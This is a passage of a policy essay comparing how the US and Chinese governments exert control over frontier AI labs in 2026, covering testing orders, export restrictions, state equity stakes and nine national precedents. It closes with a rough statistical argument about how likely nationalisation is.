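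Events in 2026 then supported the forecasts of partial control. A writer at a Washington think tank had predicted that the June 2026 executive order on voluntary model testing would in practice force companies to seek approval. Within the month, FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the prediction correct, citing the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Officials read these predictions, so the predictions may influence what happens. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast is less a description than an influence on events, because treating AI as a matter of national survival makes a militarized race more likely. The Cairo Review raises a similar concern that lab leaders who compare AI to nuclear weapons strengthen the case for the state to take over. If a government project appears in 2028, it will be hard to tell how much the forecast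 contributed to it.

### What Washington has done

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mild. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may choose those partners together with officials. An earlier version allowed 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the cut a victory for the AI industry.

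Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress sees that order as an implicit threat behind every later request, and Conner, in Lawfare in October, calls the result de facto licensing. But whether a scheme is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and Anthropic is a poor test because it was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. The framework is also secret, which makes it harder to judge whether this one is voluntary. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

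By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies should set up: controls on the models themselves, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Three months before the signing, the same government had taken one signatory's best models offline. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described American policy as a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

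The US government has also become more willing to take stakes in companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly money it had already promised as grants. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters or production abroad.

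In June 2026 Trump said the US government might take stakes in AI companies too. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, but Anthropic was not taking part. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company contribute a 5 per cent stake.

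The government could acquire large stakes in these companies cheaply only if the companies gave them away. Basu reports that Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing point to a value above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At those valuations, 51 per cent of both companies would cost more than $1.7 trillion, and 5 per cent of both would cost about $170 billion. The sum the government put into Intel would buy less than half a per cent of Anthropic. Companies that give away stakes this large presumably hope for something in return, such as a friendlier hearing from the government on chips, power or regulation.

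### What Beijing has done

The Chinese government has more ways to influence its companies, and The Cairo Review argues that this gives it less reason to seize them. The Review prefers the term "state steering". Officials can use computing power, data, government contracts and technical standards to support the projects they want. Since August 2023, developers have also had to register chatbots with the authorities before opening them to the public.

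The Chinese state funds AI partly by buying shares in companies. In January 2025 state investors set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and that spring investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into the developer Zhipu. The state can also gain influence for less money through special shares. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar investor bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both stakes seem to have been mainly about online media, so they show a method Beijing could use on AI labs more than one it has used to direct their research.

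People and technology cannot always leave China freely either. In early 2025 the American press reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In 2020, while Trump was trying to force a sale of TikTok, the Chinese government added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, so ByteDance needed permission to sell TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer.

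The argument against outright seizure is that a lab needs its best researchers, who might leave or lose interest under bureaucratic command. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing would reconsider if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if an American lab crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, it expects tighter licensing and more party officials inside the company before any expropriation. It also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. This is one analyst's reading of a system that outsiders see poorly, but it gives some reason not to assume that China is the more nationalized country in every respect.

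Sorted by the six ties between a state and a lab, the two governments' methods look like this:

| Tie | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Stake in Intel; only proposals for AI labs | City funds invest in Zhipu |
| Leadership | No appointments at labs | State-appointed director at a ByteDance subsidiary |
| Money and compute | Little direct funding | State funds and computing platforms |
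| Purchasing | Military and intelligence agencies | State bodies and state-owned companies |
| Law | Voluntary testing, with no licensing statute | Registration of public chatbots |
| Foreign dealings | Export order against Anthropic | Export licences and limits on travel |

Of the nine cases, Britain's is the most like the American arrangement. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate their models before release, much as the labs do with Britain's AI Security Institute. The big difference is that Washington can cut off a reluctant company's foreign customers within hours. China is closest to Russia's handling of Yandex before 2024. The company was privately owned then, but a golden share and an understanding with the Kremlin limited what its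 owners could do. Chinese developers also depend on the state for some of their computing power, as the teams in South Korea's contest do.

### The argument from the cases

A forecast based on the champions would run roughly as follows:

1. Governments that face the same pressures choose from the same tools.
2. The nine cases show which tools governments use on AI developers.
3. The United States and China face the same pressures.
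4. So they will use those tools too.

The first premise is true of the range of tools, but not of which tool each country chooses. Someone who knew only the pressures on Japan and South Korea could not have predicted which would choose robots and which would choose a frontier model.

The second premise is mostly true, though the list has gaps. The Cairo Review cites press reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the June order. If cloud companies start reporting on the labs whose models they host, governments will have a tool that was absent from all nine cases.

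The third premise is the weakest. The governments in the nine cases mostly want AI they do not have, so they support their own developers or bargain for access to someone else's AI. A country trying to build a champion has little reason to order its best model offline. The United States already has the strongest labs in the world, and its government worries about what their models could do. China is in between because it has strong developers but wants to stop depending on American chips.

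The conclusion is still largely true, because both governments already use most of these tools. But this can be seen directly from American and Chinese policy, so the cases mainly add some evidence of how each tool works over time.

### Objections and replies

None of the champions leads the world, so no government here has had to control a domestic lab with abilities that its own agencies could not match. This is a valid objection to using these cases to predict the situation that Aschenbrenner has in mind. The nearest precedent among the nine is Yandex. Millions of Russians relied on the company every day, and the state could not easily have built a replacement. The Kremlin gained influence over it without buying it. But a search engine cannot break into a power grid, and the people who ran Yandex could not have used it to overpower the state.

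Funding gives the smaller states leverage that the US government mostly lacks. South Korea can take chips away from a losing team, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic raise more from private investors than South Korea's whole programme costs. Their wealth also makes them much harder for the US government to buy. But they still need power, building permits, public contracts and permission to sell abroad, and officials can withhold these as effectively as a subsidy.

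Law is a more serious obstacle in the United States. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. Just Security, a legal publication, argued in June that courts would also quickly stop a compulsory licensing scheme unless the administration could point to an existing statute or get Congress to pass a new one. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models.

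But Anthropic complied with the export order in June, and OpenAI limited its own launch after only a request. A company with a legal right to refuse may still decide that a lawsuit would take too long, particularly if it has government contracts to lose. American law therefore makes a formal takeover less likely and informal pressure more attractive. In China, companies have little hope of defeating the party in court, so the party is restrained mainly by its fear of damaging a useful industry.

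The champions and their governments also react to the United States, so there are fewer than nine independent cases. G42 dropped Chinese suppliers to get American chips, and South Korea's ministers started planning a frontier project after Anthropic previewed Mythos. Some of the arrangements do have older and more local roots. France was backing computer makers in the 1960s, and the Yandex golden share dates from 2009. The dependence helps forecasters in one way, because the cases contain direct evidence about the United States, such as the conditions on G42's chips. A government that puts such conditions on allies could plausibly put similar ones on companies at home.

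### From methods to probabilities

The cases are most useful for showing how control can grow while formal ownership stays the same or changes only late. The Russian state's influence over Yandex increased in 2009, 2019 and 2024, but counting publicly owned shares would not have revealed any of these increases. Nor would it have revealed the important changes at the American labs in 2026, which were in who may receive a model and when.

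Governments can also loosen their control. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic within three weeks, and France returned Bull to private ownership, where it stayed for decades. Forecasts of staged escalation give too little weight to such reversals.

These cases are too few to give a reliable probability of takeover. In six of the nine (France, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Russia), the state had private developers it could have nationalized, and it nationalized none of them. But if each state had a 39 per cent chance of doing so, all six would still refrain about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so the record cannot rule out a chance that high at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the six amount to only three independent cases, the figure rises to 63 per cent. Applying either figure to the United States or China also requires the generous assumption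 that they are like the other countries.

The cases are even less useful for predicting timing. The Cairo Review lists events that could push Washington towards much tighter control, including a Chinese breakthrough, a military that cannot operate without frontier models, and a large training run that officials learn about too late. No government in the nine cases has yet faced any of these events while it had a leading lab of its own.
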